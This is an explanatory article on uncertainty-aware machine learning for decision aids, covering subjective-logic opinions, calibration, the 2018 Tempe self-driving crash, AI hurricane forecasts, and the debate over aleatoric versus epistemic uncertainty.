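# Uncertainty-aware machine learning for decision support

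## What an uncertainty-aware decision aid is

A decision aid is a system whose output a person or an automated planner uses to choose an action. Examples include a program that reads eye scans for a doctor and one that rates the safety of roads for a supply convoy. Many decision aids contain a learner, a model whose parameters a computer fits to data. An uncertainty-aware decision aid also reports how well its training supports each prediction and where the doubt comes from. When the support is weak, the user can wait, look again or pick the safer option.

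Ordinary learners give their users much less than an uncertainty-aware aid does. A classifier, for example, sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes one that reads zip codes. Given an image of a handwritten digit, it scores each of the ten possible digits and shows the user the top digit with its score. In a neural network, the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, so the scores look like probabilities.

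Rudner and Toner give two reasons not to read the scores that way. First, the model is trained to give correct answers, so an answer scored 99.9% is not reliably more likely to be right than one scored 95%. (The usual training objective does penalise confident mistakes to some extent, but only on the training data.) Second, the ten scores must sum to one, so the model cannot answer "none of the above". If a bug has splattered across the envelope, the model still returns a digit. Adding an eleventh class for everything else would not fix this, because developers rarely have training examples for it.

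*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabels with high scores, one as "typewriter keyboard" (83%) and the other as "stone wall" (88%). Good average accuracy also doesn't help someone decide a single case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is for her, rather than across all patients. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) makes the same point about a teacher choosing which students to send to summer school.

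### The 2018 definition

Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, called for uncertainty-aware systems, which they defined as systems that rate their uncertainty about each inference by how similar the case is to the training data and how much relevant training data there was. Such a system must also report that uncertainty to the human decision maker and explain its source. The person can then decide immediately, or first gather more information and reason about what the training did not cover.

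In *Uncertainty-aware Artificial Intelligence for More Effective Decision Making*, Kaplan, Cho and colleagues (2018) require a system to report low uncertainty when a case is representative of the training data and high uncertainty when it is not. A system that reported high uncertainty for every case would not meet the first requirement.

The definition came from five researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, Cardiff University, Ozyegin University in Turkey and Intelpoint, a US company. The laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the work as part of a US–UK research alliance on coalition operations, which ran from 2016 to 2021. The alliance's final report (DAIS ITA, 2022) explains the military interest. Coalition forces operate in places that change quickly, and partners restrict what they share, so there is little data for adapting an AI system. As a result, the system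 makes poor recommendations, and the user may have no warning of them.

*Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), on wireless engineering, uses the term more broadly than the 2018 definition. It defines uncertainty awareness as the science of identifying, quantifying, propagating and reducing uncertainties in models, algorithms and experiments, and doesn't mention a person. Whether a person is involved affects the design. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes estimating uncertainty from reporting it, and observes that a system acting alone only needs to estimate its uncertainty and be able to adjust its decisions accordingly. A system that assists a human must also report that uncertainty.

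### Four test points

Kaplan and colleagues use a drawing to explain what they want. A learner describes each input by a list of numbers, called features. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a feature space, where similar inputs lie close together. The drawing shows training examples of two classes, "x" and "o", and four new points to classify.

Point 1 sits among many x's and point 2 among many o's, so the system should give each a high belief in its class and low uncertainty. Point 3 lies on the boundary, near large and equal numbers of both, so the system should give each class a belief of about one half. The uncertainty should again be low, because there is plenty of data nearby. Point 4 lies far from every training example, so it should get little belief in either class and high uncertainty.

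Points 3 and 4 illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Point 3 has aleatoric uncertainty, which is doubt about an outcome that would remain even if one knew the true probabilities, as with the next toss of a fair coin. Point 4 has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true probabilities or the right model. More data from that part of the feature space would reduce it. Researchers dispute how to distinguish the two, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that popular definitions contradict one another. The rough distinction is enough for the drawing.

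An ordinary network can fail badly at point 4. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function inside each. A straight line outwards eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the raw class scores change in proportion to distance, so the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing, and the softmax turns that gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

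This result does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move indefinitely far from the training data. It also does not cover other network designs. Hein and colleagues showed that networks whose scores fade with distance from stored training examples give all classes nearly equal scores far from the data, which is much closer to what point 4 requires.

### Two coins

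Even if a system reported 50% for both point 3 and point 4, the user couldn't tell from the scores that the two situations are quite different. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote a similar example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on so little data that the estimate itself is unreliable.

Suppose one coin has landed heads 6 times in 10 flips, and another 600 times in 1,000. The observed frequency is 0.6 for both, but the first coin could easily be fair, while the second almost certainly is not. The true probability of heads has a wider range of plausible values for the first coin than for the second. A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability, describes that range.

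Kaplan and colleagues' version starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the first toss. After the tosses, the plausibility of a value p is proportional to a product with one factor of p for each head and one factor of (1 − p) for each tail. For the first coin, this is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, a broad curve that peaks at 0.6. For the second, it is p⁶⁰⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, a much narrower curve with the same peak. About 95% of the area under the first curve lies between 0.31 and 0.83, and about 95% of the area under the second lies between 0.57 and 0.63.

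Both curves are Dirichlet distributions, a standard family that also covers cases with more than two outcomes. The parameters, one per outcome, fully determine the curve.

### Opinions

Subjective logic, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang for reasoning with uncertain probabilities, represents a Dirichlet distribution as an opinion. An opinion consists of a belief for each possible state and an uncertainty mass, which together sum to one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes the correspondence between opinions and Dirichlet distributions as one-to-one, so either can replace the other.

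Let K be the number of possible states, and let n be the number of times a given state has occurred. Kaplan and colleagues then use these formulas:

- The Dirichlet parameter of the state is n + 1, where the 1 comes from the uniform prior.
- The Dirichlet strength S is the sum of the parameters over all states, which equals the number of observations plus K.
- The belief in the state is n/S.
- The uncertainty mass is K/S.
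- The projected probability P is (n + 1)/S, the average of the second-order distribution and the single number to use when a calculation needs one.
- The variance, which measures the spread around P, is P(1 − P)/(S + 1).

For the first coin, K is 2, and the parameters are 7 for heads and 5 for tails, so S is 12. The belief in heads is 6/12, the belief in tails is 4/12, and the remaining 2/12 is uncertainty. The second coin has parameters 601 and 401, so S is 1,002.

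| | 6 heads in 10 | 600 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameters (heads, tails) | 7, 5 | 601, 401 |
| Dirichlet strength S | 12 | 1,002 |
| Belief in heads | 0.500 | 0.599 |
| Belief in tails | 0.333 | 0.399 |
| Uncertainty mass | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| Projected probability of heads | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| Variance | 0.0187 | 0.00024 |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 0.137 | 0.015 |

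The first coin's projected probability is 0.583 rather than 0.6 because the prior still pulls it towards one half. With a thousand tosses, the prior has almost no effect. You can get the same 0.583 by dividing the uncertainty mass between the two states and adding each share to that state's belief, which here means 0.5 plus half of 0.167. Someone who had to bet on the next toss, and could neither decline nor test the coin first, would need only the projected probability. The rest of the opinion is useful when they can choose whether to act yet.

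The same arithmetic applies to the points in the drawing. If point 3 has fifty neighbours of each class (a number made up for illustration), its opinion has a belief of 0.49 in each class and an uncertainty of 0.02. Point 4 has no neighbours, so its opinion has zero belief in both classes and an uncertainty of 1. Both points have a projected probability of exactly 0.5 for each class.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, describe this total uncertainty as the "I do not know" state. They also calculate evidence from belief. If a ten-class classifier assigns a belief of 0.8 to one class and none to the others, the uncertainty is 0.2, so S must be 10/0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the favoured class amounts to 0.8 × 50 = 40 observations.

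The example shows why the uncertainty mass should be interpreted with care. An uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to 8 observations for a coin but 40 for a problem with ten classes. The mass also ignores how the evidence is divided among the classes. Ten heads in ten tosses and six heads in ten tosses both give an uncertainty of 0.167, although the variance is less than a third as large with ten heads.

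More fundamentally, the formulas assume that every observation is an independent and truthful draw from one fixed probability. If someone swaps the coin after toss 900, S is still 1,002 and the opinion appears just as certain. Kaplan's (2018) slides for the US Army, *Uncertainty-Aware AI&ML for Effective Decision Making*, list unreliable sources among the problems such a system faces. The two criteria in the definition, similarity and quantity of data, do not capture this problem.

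For a coin, the evidence is a count of past flips. A classifier that reads images rarely sees the same input twice, so it has to estimate how much relevant evidence it has. Kaplan and colleagues name three obstacles. The classifier needs a rule for converting distances in feature space into amounts of evidence. It also needs a feature space in which distance reflects similarity, which raw pixels probably don't provide. Finally, it has to compute its answer from its fitted parameters, without storing all the training data. As a solution, they propose evidential networks, which output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a softmax score.

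### Two layers

A commander choosing a route needs to know more than what a camera sees, so Kaplan and colleagues split the decision aid into two layers. The lower layer is a learner that processes raw data, such as a neural network that classifies video of a marketplace as normal or violent. The upper layer combines that classification with other observations to calculate the probabilities that the decision depends on, such as the probability that a given route is safe.

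The upper layer of their design is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Each table cell in a standard Bayesian network holds a single number, but in their version, which they call a subjective Bayesian network, it holds an opinion, because people filled in the tables from a limited number of past cases. The lower layer also passes up an opinion about the video, including the uncertainty.

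The split follows the wider plan of their research project, which *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) describes as four layers spread across the partners in a coalition. One layer fuses information to estimate the current situation, and another uses that estimate for prediction and reasoning.

Both layers have to represent uncertainty because either can introduce it. The video network may process a scene unlike anything in its training data, in which case someone should watch the footage. Or it may classify the scene correctly, but the scene may be so rare that the tables in the upper layer are based on two or three past cases, and watching the footage will not help much. If the lower layer output only a label, the upper layer would process a guess as if it were certain, and no later step could recover the missing uncertainty.

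In 2018 the researchers could calculate how uncertain a result was better than they could explain why. They still had to work out how to isolate the observations behind the uncertainty in each result and how to show the decision maker the chain of reasoning. When the DAIS ITA alliance closed, it reported methods for both layers and tests on simulated and academic data sets, but noted that evaluation still needed relevant military data.

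### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Two more terms are basic to judging such a system. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated system gives eye scans an 80% chance of disease, about eight in ten of those scans show disease. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those the system was trained on, such as a snowy Boston street for a self-driving car trained only on data from San Francisco.

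A system can be well calibrated and still be useless for a single case. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that a predictor which gives every input the same base rate is calibrated, but gives no information about which inputs it will get wrong. A system that is calibrated on familiar data can also lose that calibration on unfamiliar data. They tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features for a simple classifier, on satellite and aerial photographs, then added simulated cloud. Under full cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15, and almost every model was overconfident.

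However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on photographs like those they were trained on, with confidence scores lower than their actual accuracy.

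## Deciding whether a decision needs it

An uncertainty estimate takes work to build and check, and it is worth that work only if someone acts differently because of it. Kaplan and colleagues argue that public bodies face many decisions where such an estimate would be useful, and they sketch three examples.

### Three scenarios

Security staff at a large event recognise a known group from a social media photo or camera footage. The group has never appeared at this kind of event, and nothing in its ideology links it to the occasion, so existing models have no basis for predicting what it intends. A system that gives only a single answer would still return a threat level, based on the group's behaviour elsewhere. The officer in charge would not be able to tell whether a "low threat" rating was based on fifty similar events or none.

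In the policing example, officers find someone under the influence of a familiar drug in a rural area. In cities, the drug is associated with predictable gang activity. A system that had learned this pattern would predict gangs in the rural area too, and the police might prepare for dealers who aren't there.

The health example is an outbreak of a known disease in a place where nobody has seen or studied it, such as a tropical disease in a polar region. A model would predict its spread using infection rates from the tropics. Officials would then plan hospital beds around a single forecast curve, with no indication that it was a guess.

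In all three cases, the recognition step may be correct and backed by plenty of training data, whether it is a face match, a drug test or a diagnosis. But there is little or no data for predicting what happens next when a familiar thing turns up in an unfamiliar setting. An alarm that only checked whether the photo or blood sample looked unusual would not go off. Kaplan and colleagues add that conditions in such cases change quickly, so probabilities that were right last year may be wrong now.

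These are sketches of a few lines each, without data. A fatal car crash and two hurricane seasons offer more to go on.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. That year, Kaplan and colleagues cited press coverage of the crash to support their warning that systems which do not assess their own inferences can cause flawed decisions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in detail.

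According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and the label largely determined the path it predicted for each object. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It refined these predictions using the object's earlier positions, but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

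| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the test vehicle's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
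| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the test vehicle's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than a set limit. The system then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. Uber expected the human operator to take over if the danger was real, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

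After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision. By then, braking could not prevent it, so the system began to slow the vehicle gently and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

Committing to one label at a time caused much of the failure. A system that kept a probability for each label could have kept her earlier positions and planned for several paths, including one across the road. The label changes were also a rough measure of uncertainty. The NTSB's braking tests imply that the vehicle could have stopped in time if full braking had begun as late as about two seconds before impact, so a rule to slow down whenever an object's label keeps changing would have had time to work.

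However, Uber fixed the fault without an uncertainty estimate. It changed the system to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation, its September 2018 software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact and braked in time. A lack of data doesn't explain the failure well either. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, but the designers had not included such crossings among a pedestrian's possible goals.

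The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's weak safety practices contributed. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this ordinary system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is closer to what Kaplan and colleagues had in mind, since a person is in charge and has days to act. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI-based models in its real-time work in 2025. The most accurate came from Google DeepMind, which trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

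The model produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures for the same storm. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports an ensemble of 50 forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, a number chosen to capture rare but serious outcomes. Google describes the method as modelling both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. According to the supplement to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the ensemble combines four trained versions of the model, and random numbers fed into each forecast make it differ from the others. Roughly, disagreement among the four versions reflects epistemic uncertainty, which training left unresolved, and the random numbers represent aleatoric uncertainty, the unpredictability of the weather itself.

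In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) measured how far each 2025 forecast put the storm's centre from its true position. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km).

| | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (ensemble average) | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
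| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 | 35.1 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 | 30.0 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

The five-day figures come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, and the comparison leaves out the season's first storms, which came before the DeepMind model was available. But Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's track forecasts were still the most accurate across the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026, ahead of the NHC's own. Google DeepMind found that the model's three-day forecasts for storms from 2023 and 2024 were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

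These error figures all measure the accuracy of the ensemble's average, which is a single answer. They don't measure whether the spread around that average is useful, and there is less evidence on that. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that AI models and physics-based models make different types of errors. Comparing them helps forecasters see the full range of what could happen.

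Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, is a widely cited case. Slides from NOAA, the agency that includes the NHC, list a large spread between models, weak steering winds and uncertainty about how fast the storm would develop. Even so, four days before landfall the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles. Hogsett credits the AI models with settling very early on the likely track and intensity, but warns against judging a tool by one storm. The case mostly shows that the models' predictions were accurate, and it is hard to say how much their uncertainty estimates contributed.

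The National Hurricane Center (NHC) draws its best-known public graphic, the forecast cone, from circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors over the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. The circles do not depend on the ensemble's spread, so they are the same size whether the models agree or disagree about a storm. The NHC also builds its storm-surge flooding maps from the official forecast plus historical errors. Users of these two products therefore see how uncertain forecasts are on average, even though forecasters can see how uncertain the forecast is for a particular storm.

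### The argument, premise by premise

The case for uncertainty-aware aids depends on five premises.

1. **Some important decisions involve cases that the training data barely cover.** This is easy to accept, although how often it happens varies by field. One example is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. It accounted for about 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025, and Cangialosi and colleagues name it as the main reason the NHC missed its target for two-day intensity error (13.7 knots against a goal of 10). Tempe suggests that the premise is too narrow, since a system can also fail on a case that its designers had plenty of chances to see.

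2. **A system that gives only its best answer can be badly wrong in such cases without warning.** This has the firmest support of the five. It fits the proof about ReLU networks, the overconfident image encoders under simulated cloud, and Tempe, where each label and path looked definite until the next one replaced it.

3. **The system can tell which cases these are.** This is much less secure. Alet and colleagues use a standard check for ensembles, the spread/skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the forecasts by the typical error of their average. A ratio of 1 means that the spread is the right size on average, and a ratio below 1 means overconfidence. But an average of 1 could hide too much spread for easy storms and too little for hard ones.

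4. **A better action is available when support is weak.** Kaplan and colleagues expect people to reason beyond the data or to gather more of it. In the same paper they describe human reasoning as flawed by confirmation bias, groupthink and loss aversion, and they offer no evidence that people do better on cases without precedent. Hogsett calls the official forecast more skilful than any single model over many storms, but in 2025 the DeepMind model beat it on three-day tracks in both oceans. So "ask a human" is not automatically the better action. Waiting, slowing down or preparing for several outcomes may be.

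5. **The person or planner takes that action when it is needed, and not too often otherwise.** The Tempe operator was there to take over and wasn't watching. Whether people respond well to stated doubt depends on how a system presents it, and only experiments with users can settle that.

If all five hold, reporting the doubt should improve decisions. If one of them fails, the estimate may add cost and nothing else.

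### Four objections

Money may be better spent on improving accuracy than on estimating uncertainty. Uber's repairs support this, because a better model of pedestrians removed the problem in simulation. Better accuracy also means uncertainty matters in fewer decisions. Over the past couple of decades, the NHC has cut its one- to three-day Atlantic track errors by about 75%, so fewer towns face a close call. But the remaining errors are uneven. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the NHC's average error exceeds its median error at every forecast range because a few forecasts go very wrong. The average understates the error for towns affected by those forecasts. Developers can also improve uncertainty estimates without giving up accuracy, as DeepMind did when it went from 50 scenarios to 1,000 and kept its accuracy lead.

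Others argue that a calibrated probability already expresses the necessary doubt, which is largely right for a one-off choice between acting and not acting, as with the bet on the coin. But often people must first decide whether to gather more information, and the probability alone does not settle that. Calibration also holds only on average over many cases. The NHC's cone should contain about two-thirds of storm positions if errors stay as they have been, but it is too narrow for a storm that is unusually hard to forecast.

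Practitioners tend to worry more about alarms that nobody heeds. Uber's engineers distrusted their car's alarm enough to add a one-second delay during which the car ignored it. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but this is weak reassurance because it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before. A better answer to the worry is that a system can respond to doubt without sounding an alarm. It can change its default action, for example by easing off the accelerator, which does little harm if the doubt is groundless.

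The hardest objection to answer is that an uncertainty estimate may fail where it is needed most. A model learns to estimate its uncertainty from the same data it learns to predict from, so a gap in the data can distort both. Four versions of a model trained on the same storms can agree and all be wrong. The practical defence is to base part of the uncertainty estimate on evidence from outside the model. NHC forecasters compare AI models with physics-based ones that fail differently, and a record of past errors doesn't depend on any model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Neither helps much with an event unlike any in the record, which limits how much reliability anyone should promise.

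### What rules and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to a legal requirement to report uncertainty, though it does not explicitly require an uncertainty figure with each output. Providers of systems it classes as high-risk must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and avoid relying on them too much. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

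The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and tell users about known limitations. Such guidance is not binding. These intervals also describe uncertainty about the device's average performance, not about an individual patient.

Defence proposals go further. Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2023 article in a US Air Force journal, proposed a military standard that would attach an uncertainty figure to every piece of digital information. Later systems could then combine the figures, and commanders could set the certainty that each type of action requires. Reed's example is a program that identifies spacecraft from infrared data:

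- Above 95% certainty, the program updates the official catalogue automatically.
- Between 75% and 95%, it looks for a match in signals intelligence or sends the case to a person.

Reed's standard ties the level of doubt directly to an action, which the EU and FDA texts do not do. But as with the two coins, a single percentage does not show how much evidence lies behind it. The standard is a proposal with no effective date, and Reed presents it as a way to meet the ethical principles for AI that the Defense Department adopted in 2020.

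### A test for a single decision

Three questions help to decide whether a particular decision needs an uncertainty-aware aid.

**Would a different level of doubt change the action?** Alet and colleagues score forecasts with a simple model in which protection costs C and prevents a loss of L. Protection is worth buying when the probability of the event is higher than C/L. If closing a factory costs $100,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million (invented figures), the threshold is 10%. If the forecast is 12% but could easily be 3% or 30%, the plausible range includes the threshold, and the manager has a good reason to wait for the next forecast. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the doubt doesn't change the action.

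**Is there time to act on it?** The NHC issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before, so a town can prepare in stages. In the Tempe crash, the label first changed 5.2 seconds before impact, and from 3.8 seconds it switched back and forth. That was enough time for the car to slow itself down, but probably too little for someone looking at a phone to work out what was wrong.

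**Can anyone measure and check the uncertainty?** Weather forecasters can, because they make many similar predictions and soon learn the outcomes. In 2025 the NHC issued 664 forecasts of whether an area of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but seven-day probabilities of 10–30% were too low. Kaplan and colleagues' three scenarios are the hardest cases for this question. A system can usefully warn that there are no relevant past cases, but nobody can check a precise probability against events that have never happened.

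A café owner deciding whether to carry the outdoor tables inside before a storm does not need an uncertainty estimate for the forecast. Suppose the work costs $20 and the tables are worth $2,000, so carrying them in is worthwhile if the chance of damaging wind is above 1%. The forecast gives a 30% chance, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%. The owner has time to act, and the weather service can measure the uncertainty, but the owner should carry the tables in either way because every figure in that range is above 1%.

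## Telling the kinds of uncertainty apart

The café owner could ignore the doubt because it did not change the choice. When doubt does change the choice, how to respond depends on where the doubt comes from. In Kaplan and colleagues' drawing, more data would help at point 4, where the uncertainty is called epistemic, but not at point 3, where it is called aleatoric. Both terms are hard to define, though easy to illustrate.

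### The standard account

Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite two earlier works for the terms "epistemic" and "aleatory" (or "aleatoric"). One is a 1996 paper by Hora on eliciting probabilities, which uses hazardous waste management as its example. The other, *Aleatory or epistemic?* by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), gives engineers a practical rule. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise.

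Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. They can find the word's meaning (head) in a dictionary, but no reference book will help them predict how the coin will land.

### The entropy formula

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If p is the probability of "yes", the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome with a 90% chance of "yes" has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

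After training, a learner may find several models plausible, each with its own probability for the outcome. The usual formula takes the entropy of their average prediction and splits it in two:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies. It is the doubt that would remain, on average, if we knew which model was right, so researchers usually label it aleatoric. The mutual information between the outcome and the model is the doubt that this knowledge would remove, on average, and researchers usually label it epistemic. Researchers dispute these labels but not the arithmetic. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, point out that the split follows directly from a basic rule of entropy, and they trace the formula's popularity to a 2016 thesis by Gal.

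Suppose a learner finds exactly two models plausible, and equally so:

| Probabilities the two models give | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

If both models give the outcome a probability of 0.5, learning which model is right would leave the outcome just as uncertain, but if one gives 0 and the other gives 1, it would remove the uncertainty.

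The same formula applies to the two coins from earlier if we treat each possible probability of heads as a model. The coin with 10 tosses has a total entropy of 0.98 bits, of which only 0.058 bits are epistemic. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, the epistemic part is 0.0007 bits. So even after ten tosses, nearly all the uncertainty about the next toss comes from chance.

### Conflicting definitions

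Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean, and show that they clash even on the learner whose two models give 0 and 1:

- If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, as in the formula, it is at its maximum.
- If it means the number of models still plausible, it is close to its minimum, because the data have ruled out everything except two.
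- If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data lies nearby, which the example does not specify.

The third definition is closest to the one Kaplan and colleagues used in 2018. A figure labelled "epistemic uncertainty" could be any of three quite different things.

When someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every probability of heads as equally plausible, the formula attributes most of their uncertainty to chance. By Alamri and colleagues' calculation, converted to bits, the epistemic part is only 0.28, compared with 1 for the models that give probabilities of 0 and 1. The other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. This split makes sense as a forecast of how much doubt would remain after learning the true probability, because most of the possible coins are fairly unpredictable, but it makes much less sense as a measure of how little someone knows.

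Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the model can only learn straight ones. Even with unlimited data, its best straight boundary will misplace some cases, and its predictions will be less certain than they need to be. Some researchers call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric because no amount of data removes it, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

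Alamri and colleagues simulated a problem of this kind with known probabilities and trained neural networks of different widths on 20,000 examples. The narrowest networks, with one or two hidden units, were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have fixed this, so the excess uncertainty would usually count as noise, yet it vanished as the networks got wider. With only 200 examples, the widest networks almost memorised the data and became overconfident, so the networks with the least uncertainty were not the closest to the true probabilities.

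Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that model bias affects widely used methods in general. When a method does not account for this bias, its aleatoric estimate is too high and its epistemic estimate is too low. This error is more harmful than the reverse, because a team that believes the remaining uncertainty is noise will stop trying to improve the model.

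### The split depends on the model

The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart partly because the same uncertainty can change category when the modeller changes the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the learner has only one measurement of each case. In the overlap, the learner cannot tell the classes apart however many cases it sees, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A second measurement separates the classes completely, but the learner then has a harder model to fit and needs more data, so its epistemic uncertainty goes up.

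Earthquake engineers have seen this happen over decades. Douglas (2017), in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, shows variability moving from aleatory to epistemic as prediction methods become more sophisticated. For example, a simple model might treat differences in shaking between two sites as random scatter, while a more detailed one attributes them to the local soil, which someone could measure.

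The two kinds also mix within a single estimate. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers must estimate its randomness from a limited historical record, so their estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty is itself epistemically uncertain.

Whether a chatbot's uncertainty is reducible can depend on whether the chatbot can ask a question. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of the query "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. The chatbot can reduce its uncertainty about which country the user means if it can ask, but not if it must answer immediately.

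Not all randomness is a matter of convention. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, agree that a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the details of the throw. Radioactive decay is different, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model would make it predictable. For most decision aids, though, the uncertainty is more like that of a die roll, and "irreducible" means that nobody plans to reduce it with the model and measurements at hand.

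### Measuring doubt by the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) propose dropping the two categories and starting from the decision. They measure uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall, on average, after collecting more data in a specified way.

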